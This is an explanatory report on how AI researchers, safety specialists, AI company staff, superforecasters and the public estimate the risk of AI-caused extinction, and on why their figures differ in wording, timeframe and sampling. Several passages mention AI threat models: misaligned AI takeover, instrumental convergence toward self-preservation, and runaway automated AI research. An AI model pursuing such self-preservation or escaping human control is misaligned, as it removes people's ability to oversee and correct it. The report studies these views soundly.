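# How estimates of AI risk differ between researchers, industry practitioners and the public

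## What is being estimated, and who is being asked

Estimates of AI risk are people's judgements of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause severe harm, up to human extinction. Academics have surveyed AI specialists on this for more than a decade, and pollsters and forecasting organisations now ask versions of the same question of company staff, practised forecasters and the general public. Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because there are none. The estimates range from far below one in a million to near certainty.

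Estimates of AI risk seem to conflict. In September 2026, about two-thirds of American adults told the polling firm Public First that there is at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Yet Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5%. On those two figures, the public looks far more alarmed than researchers. But experts gave the higher estimate when asked about a smaller, more specific disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

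Part of the conflict between these figures is only apparent. Two-thirds is a share of people, while 5% is a probability. The "experts" behind the 62% figure are also a different kind of group from the researchers behind the 5% figure.

### The groups

In this report, an AI researcher is anyone who publishes at AI conferences or in AI journals, whatever their specialty or employer. Grace and colleagues similarly invited people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year to take their survey, and 2,778 took part. Someone who works on image recognition or cheaper training methods can qualify without ever having thought hard about extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but are not known to have any unusual skill at forecasting.

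A safety specialist is someone whose main work is reducing severe risks from AI. An industry practitioner builds, deploys or manages AI or software in a company, which includes both staff at the leading AI developers and programmers at banks. The public means adults in general, although many American polls cover only registered voters. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to AI or to events decades away.

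These groups overlap. A safety specialist at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, who also publishes at a machine-learning conference is a researcher, a safety specialist and an industry practitioner, and could appear in surveys of all three. So "industry" cannot be treated as the unworried group. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a researcher who had just left Anthropic as claiming that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all." This is one person's account of colleagues and does not measure how common the belief is. In the broader group of people who have ever worked in technology, concern is close to that of the general public. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 43% of them were concerned that a technology would end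 the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. The question was about any technology, not AI in particular.

"Expert" is the loosest label of all. The 62% figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Of the 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 (fewer than a quarter) were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry. If later waves have a similar mix, a LEAP expert is about as likely to study policy as to build technology.

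Other studies use the word "expert" differently. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI. The experts in their "concerned" group were referred by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community, a movement in which worry about AI is common. This was a sensible way to recruit the worried participants the study needed, but their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees at a public lecture at Harvard and let them rate their own familiarity with the arguments. Ten of the 89 chose "expert level".

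### Worry, likelihood and priority

Surveys measure at least four different things under the heading of AI risk, and news reports often run them together.

Some surveys measure worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. We can infer little from this about how likely they think that is. People can be very concerned about something improbable because it would be so terrible, and the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do. Surveys of specialists have the same problem. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that the answers don't show whether a scenario was rated highly because it seemed especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

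A second kind of question asks for a likelihood in words. In Public First's poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. It is unclear what respondents meant by "moderate", and even researchers assign different numbers to such words. Kestin and Soares printed "unlikely" beside the range 5–20%, whereas Grace and colleagues used it for 10–40%. In ordinary speech, "risk" also combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so an AI researcher who privately puts extinction at 5% might well choose "moderate" in an opinion poll and be counted in the alarmed majority.

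Numerical probabilities avoid this ambiguity. They also allow a fairer comparison between the two headline figures, because one can count how many researchers gave at least a certain probability. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Two-thirds of the public saw a moderate risk or worse, so that still looks like a gap, but a much smaller one than "two-thirds against 5%" suggests.

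The last is priority, meaning how much attention or money the risk should get compared with other problems. Answers depend heavily on whether respondents have to choose between problems. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those voters could agree without choosing AI over anything else. When pollsters ask voters to pick the one or two most important issues facing the country, they have to choose AI over issues such as prices, crime or health care, and only 4% did so in the July 2026 figures from Puck (2026).

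The same person can also think extinction from AI is likely without treating AI as a priority, or the reverse. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So more than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above AI. Jain interprets this to mean that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some of them may also have ticked "likely" without holding much of a belief, and a poll of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

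Superforecasters show the reverse pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid such threats, superforecasters as a group gave AI the largest share.

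That is consistent, because priority depends on the probability, the size of the loss and what additional effort could achieve. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of losing nearly all of them is an expected loss of around 30 million lives, before counting future generations. The superforecasters also seem to have thought of AI as neglected. When the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any catastrophic risk, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. A survey that recorded only their probabilities would have made them look unconcerned.

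### The outcome, the period and the condition

The term p(doom) informally refers to a person's own probability of disaster from AI. It has no agreed definition, so people's figures are hard to compare. A usable probability needs a stated outcome and period, plus any assumptions the forecaster should make.

Four outcomes recur in the surveys. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans; the 2022 tournament set the threshold at a world population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe also includes any equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Grace and colleagues asked about this wider outcome ("human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"), so reporting their 5% as the chance of extinction is slightly wrong. In the forecasting panels, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five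 years. The fourth outcome is a smaller disaster, which the LEAP question defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Some of these outcomes could happen without the others. Humanity could recover fully within a century from a catastrophe that killed a billion people, and in principle humans could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. When one outcome includes another, the broader one gets the higher estimate, as expected. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 3% for extinction.

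The period matters just as much. Those experts put extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, so quoting either figure without its date could make them sound relaxed or worried. Opinion polls often give no date, which may help explain the puzzle about the public. Anything that destroys humanity also kills at least 50 people, so a consistent person can't think extinction by 2050 more likely than a disaster that kills at least 50 people by then. But someone can consistently fear that AI will destroy humanity eventually and still doubt that it will cause a disaster of a specified size in the next 24 years. This doesn't show that members of the public reason this way, and different people answered the two surveys.

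Changing both the outcome and the period can nearly erase a disagreement. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group's final median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The two groups then considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms that included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being. On that question the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, which suggests that they disagreed much less about whether AI would cause great harm than about when it would happen and how severe it would be.

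A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first, a condition that can easily be lost in a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios. The median forecast was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To estimate the overall probability, a forecaster weights each forecast by the likelihood of its scenario. If these were the only two possibilities and a forecaster who accepted both medians gave rapid progress a one-in-five chance, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. A headline that reported only the 10% figure would nearly triple that forecaster's overall estimate.

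The conditions attached to a question can raise or lower the estimates. Kestin and Soares took the main extinction question from Grace and colleagues, but told their audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and to choose from seven ranges instead of entering a number. The median answer before the talk fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares warn that the added assumption may have raised the figures, although people attending a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably differed from AI researchers anyway. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also gave estimates for a world with pragmatic mitigations in place. Even then, they judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The list includes inequality and unemployment,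 which suggests a much looser sense of "catastrophic" than the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Medians, means and samples

Most of the figures so far are medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order from lowest to highest, and the mean is the arithmetic average. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60%. The median is 5%, and the mean is (0 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.2%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 99%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 25%.

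Real answers about AI have this lopsided shape, with many people near zero and a long tail of high estimates. The researchers whose median estimate was 5% had a mean of 16.2%. Both are correct summaries, so a writer can choose the median to sound calm or the mean to sound alarming. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean partly reflects the worried minority's higher estimates. Neither is evidence that the group agrees, since only one person in five in the example above believes 5%.

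How far these figures apply beyond the people who answered depends on how the surveyors found them. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, usually because the pollster draws names or addresses at random. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) covers a poll on a panel of this type. In an opt-in panel, which the Harvard Harris Poll (2025) uses, the pollster picks from people who volunteer to take surveys, often for small rewards. Both pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and region. Weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a strong prior interest in AI. The response rate is the share of those invited who take part. For Grace and colleagues it was 15%, which they describe as typical of large expert surveys. A low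 rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, and a high rate doesn't correct for a skewed invitation list. Everyone at the Harvard lecture had chosen to attend, so the results may be skewed even though about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys.

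## Surveys of published AI researchers

The 5% median comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. The first two surveys went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part in 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal. They gathered about 21,800 names from papers published the year before, found email addresses for 92% of them, and offered each person $50 for a survey that took around 16 minutes. With 2,778 respondents, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

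Grace and colleagues showed each respondent a random selection of questions so that the survey could include more. In a general question, they asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three versions of a direct question about extinction or similar disempowerment. About half saw the basic version and about a quarter saw each of the others.

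According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two kinds of question. Splitting respondents between versions has caused some confusion, because a reader who sees only 655 answers to one version may conclude that most people skipped the subject. The versions were assigned at random, so each smaller group should resemble the whole.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

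The median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% come from the basic version, which set no deadline. The other versions produced medians of 5% and 10%. On the general question, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, compared with between 41% and 51% on the direct ones.

Answers varied widely around the median. In the study's preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of answers to the basic version spanned 19 percentage points. The top quarter of respondents must therefore have given at least 19%, nearly four times the median. On the general question, one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, while about four in ten gave it less than 5%.

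Many AI researchers think both very good and very bad outcomes are possible. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those people gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among people who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, Bao and colleagues found that the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

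The direct questions also covered disempowerment, so it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented on outcomes other than everyone dying, and AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability.

The repeated questions allow comparisons over time:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
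| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their forecast for human-level AI by 13 years, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers as a group may not have considered an earlier arrival more dangerous. Or they may have used 5% as a round number for "unlikely but worth taking seriously", in which case small changes of opinion would hardly move the median.

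Other surveys of published researchers have produced different figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who asked 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors the same general question and got a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 authors in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed. Because the question was about plausibility, this result doesn't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

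The 2023 results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but no post listed on its blog through the end of that month reports them. The latest published ESPAI answers therefore appear to be from October 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

In the 2023 ESPAI wave, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but the questions were different, so the results don't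 measure a change.

### The other harms researchers worry about

Grace and colleagues also showed 1,345 of the 2023 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

- AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
- AI systems manipulating public opinion on a large scale: 79%
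- AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsening economic inequality: 71%

The scenario closest to the usual extinction story, in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, ranked seventh of eleven by level of concern. However, more than 30% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about each scenario.

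Grace and colleagues also gave respondents a summary of a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system may follow its instructions exactly and still not do what people meant. Just over half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today.

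Of the 671 respondents who were asked about people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% said these concerns were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. This is consistent with giving extinction a 5% chance, because a researcher can think that the danger is real and that most people who worry about it misunderstand how AI works.

### Asking researchers what worries them

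In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticise ESPAI for asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. Their own survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

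The team first released results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They collected the names of everyone who posted a paper in four AI categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, about 165,000 people. They emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of those invited. This group is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, as well as social scientists who study its effects. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

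Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. O'Donovan and colleagues read the answers and assigned each one up to three of 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Roughly 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. More researchers named hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%). One person who worried about how people would use AI added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

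The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. They counted "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, separately at 4.0%. Human disempowerment was another 1.0%, and there were vaguer categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%). One answer could fall into several categories, but if none did, the five would total 12%. The share of researchers whose main worry was something like losing control of advanced AI was therefore probably above 3%, and at most about 12%.

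O'Donovan and colleagues also gave respondents lists of possible harms and benefits from an earlier survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Some 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, against 57% of the public. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from the UK, but the team found no substantial differences when they looked at UK-based researchers separately.

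### Why 3% and half can both be true

About 3% of researchers name existential risk unprompted, and more than half give it at least a 5% chance when asked. Both results can be accurate, because the questions measure different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is certain that AI is already spreading misinformation. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry and still answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction. Her answers are consistent, but they would place her outside the 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and in the majority in Grace and colleagues' survey.

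An open question that allows one answer also produces low figures for every worry. In ESPAI, 86% of researchers said misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, but under 9% named it in the UCL survey, about a tenth of the ESPAI share. At the same ratio, about 3% would name a worry that a third of researchers share. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a figure of 3% is a poor measure of the level of concern.

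*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's popular account of the survey for RAI UK, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The open question can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't separate researchers who dismiss extinction from those who give it a 10% chance and worry more about something else. The answers do show that existential risk is rarely the first thing on researchers' minds, despite its prominence in public debate. ESPAI's probabilities couldn't have revealed this.

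ESPAI's figures are just as easy to overread, because when a survey requires a number, even people who have never considered the subject supply one. AI Impacts reports that researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. The group uses this to argue that committed worriers don't account for the headline result, and the evidence for that is good. But some of the 5% answers therefore came from people who had, at most, discussed the subject a few times. Those answers may be closer to a quick guess than a settled belief.

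Some researchers object to the extinction questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics said that vague talk of extinction distracts from urgent problems AI is already causing. Some also suspected that funding from the effective altruism movement had influenced how AI Impacts framed the questions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers believe in the risk. The first objection is about priorities and could be right even if every number in ESPAI were accurate. On funding, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any particular backer. The questions are public, so readers can judge the wording without knowing anyone's motives.

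### Differences by employer, specialty and familiarity

Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median probability of extremely good outcomes, 12.75% compared with 10%. All the respondents had published at a leading venue, so the results are weak evidence about the views of the many engineers and managers in AI companies who don't publish.

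In the UCL survey, researchers in firms differed from other researchers more in their attitudes than in their fears. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Almost none of them named environmental harm. Respondents were more sharply divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Researchers' beliefs about what AI will be able to do thus seem to matter more than where they work.

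Specialty seems to make little difference to answers in ESPAI, judging by publication venue. Respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the full 2023 sample, which covered a wider range of AI research. Seniority also made only a modest difference. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 48% of those with more than twenty years in their field. Place of study made a larger difference, as researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct extinction questions, twice the median for those who took it in Europe or North America.

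People who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, with a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment against 5% among those who had thought little about it. It is unclear how large this difference is, because the paper's figures for the general question conflict. One table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but another puts their median at 5%. If both tables describe the same people, they can't both be right, since at most half of a group can be above its median. It is also unclear whether thinking about the arguments makes people more worried or worried people spend more time thinking about them.

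Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. This prediction is central to many arguments for extinction risk. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

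### What a sample of authors can show

Sampling people by their publications spares surveyors from deciding whose opinion counts and gives a fair test of claims about the field as a whole. ESPAI is equally good evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously and the claim that most researchers expect disaster.

Samples of published researchers represent AI companies less well. Most of the UCL respondents worked in universities, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views will become harder to learn as companies dominate the field and keep more of their work secret. Surveys may also miss people who avoided AI because they doubted its potential. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented.

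Neither survey shows that publishing in machine learning makes someone good at predicting its effects on society. Knowing how to improve an image classifier gives a researcher no special knowledge of how governments will regulate AI, how companies will compete or how people will respond to a crisis, all of which affect the risk of extinction. Grace and colleagues cite earlier research in which subject-matter experts forecast poorly. Their respondents were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but for every occupation they reached 50% only at 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

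Researchers' technical forecasts can sometimes be checked. In 2023 they expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems that AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). One early success doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were overall. Researchers who misjudged progress in mathematics may not have misjudged the risk of extinction, and forecasts of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. That works when people's errors cancel out. If most researchers underestimate how fast AI will improve, averaging thousands of their answers won't remove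 that error.

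## Surveys of safety specialists and of people who work in industry

Safety specialists give estimates of AI risk several times higher than the 5% median among published AI researchers. Far less is known about the views of AI company staff, who may know the newest systems best. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed a public statement about slowing AI development, but nobody appears to have published a representative survey of how likely they think extinction is.

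### Safety specialists in 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

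These figures are easy to misquote because the question covered every possible cause. Most attendees probably had AI foremost in mind, but one attributed most of their estimate to the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war. The 25% figure also includes disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if present-day humans were gone but people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

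The organisers chose whom to invite, and someone who doubts the danger is unlikely to become a leader in preventing it. One critic complained that the guest list favoured a single circle within AI safety, close to effective altruism, and guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that this was fair for an event focused on existential risk. Critics listed groups outside that circle, including academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have lowered the median, and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have raised it. It is therefore unclear whether 25% is too high or too low an estimate of what safety specialists as a whole believe, but it is almost certainly too high for AI experts in general.

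Attendees also rated whether people working on these risks should put more or less effort into each one, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). A takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, averaged −0.14, while people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. Because the organisers asked about changes to current effort, these ratings don't show which danger attendees thought was greater. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest threat and still believe that it already gets enough effort.

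### Why the older surveys don't show a trend

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed people who studied long-term AI risk. About 117 people received the survey, including researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, and 44 replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two causes. The median answer was 20% for "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

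It is tempting to put these figures beside the 25% from 2026 and conclude that five years of rapid progress in AI left specialists' views unchanged. But the questions differed in the outcome, the cause and the period, and the two groups of respondents came from different lists. A third survey, from August 2020, shows how much such differences can matter:

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
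|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 (second question) | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what was intended, at any time | 30% | about 40% |
| February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 2020 and 2021 surveys took place nine months apart and drew on overlapping organisations, yet the 2021 median was three times the 2020 median. The 2020 figure should have been higher, because its question included deliberate misuse of AI, which Bensinger's second question left out.

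Differences in who replied explain part of the gap. Of the 27 people in Bensinger's survey who named an employer, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in 2020. The MIRI respondents gave a median of 70% on the second question. Excluding them and the people who named no employer lowers the mean from about 40% to 28%, but the median only to 26%, so MIRI can't account for the whole gap. Respondents in 2020 also picked from a list with fourteen options below 10%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

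Since two surveys less than a year apart can differ this much, a change of a few percentage points between 2021 and 2026 is almost no evidence of a trend. In each survey, though, the typical specialist gave at least double the typical published researcher's 5%. People inside the field can also misjudge their colleagues' views. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to the first question, but only 11 of the 19 who qualified did.

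Bensinger also reported a median of 26% among OpenAI respondents on the second question, a rare figure from inside a leading AI developer. But he had sought people there who researched long-term AI topics. These respondents were safety specialists working in industry, so their answers are weak evidence of what the engineers, product managers and executives around them believed.

### Staff of the leading developers

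*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest to comparing staff of the leading developers with other researchers. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at a leading developer, four had left one and nine were academics. The interviews were mainly about AI that does the work of AI researchers. Such systems might help to build better systems, which would then build even better ones, in a hypothetical runaway process called an intelligence explosion.

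The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and most of the participants who had little concern about the risks were academics. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction. Their sample was not random, because they found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations. Only seven participants were current company researchers, so one person changing their mind would shift that group's result by 14 percentage points.

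The main count is uncertain, though both reported figures are more than half of the 25 participants. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 20 saw automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses one of the study's charts and counts only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

A public statement has larger numbers but is weaker evidence about the typical employee. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,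 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. By early August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

This shows that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond a handful of dissenters, but not what share of staff are concerned. Among those who didn't sign the petition, people who disagreed can't be distinguished from people who never saw it or feared for their jobs. The petition also asked only that the government have a way of slowing AI down in case it becomes necessary. Someone could support that while putting the chance of extinction at 1%, or while worrying mainly about cyberattacks or unemployment.

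Public statements by company leaders have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. He had also called for federal licensing of AI, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. These statements don't show whether he became less worried or stayed just as worried but came to think licensing was a poor remedy. Surveying executives anonymously about a defined outcome and date could distinguish between these possibilities.

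Staff at different companies may also hold different views. TechSpot reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that staff there understood the stakes well while many at OpenAI had not absorbed them. He also claimed that senior employees worried most. Anthropic's large share of the signatures fits his account, but it could also reflect how the statement spread or how safe employees felt about signing.

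### Whether company staff expect faster progress

Someone who expects faster progress has reason to expect more danger, because people need time to test new systems, write rules and correct mistakes. In 17 of their 25 interviews, Field and colleagues heard concern that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups how fast they expected AI to improve. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants divided 100% probability among three scenarios for the end of 2030. The slow and rapid ones resembled LEAP's, with AI either still an assistant or surpassing humans at most tasks. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. The average answers were:

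| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (27 company staff, 25 policy researchers) | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Economists (69) | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public (401) | 41% | 41% | 18% |

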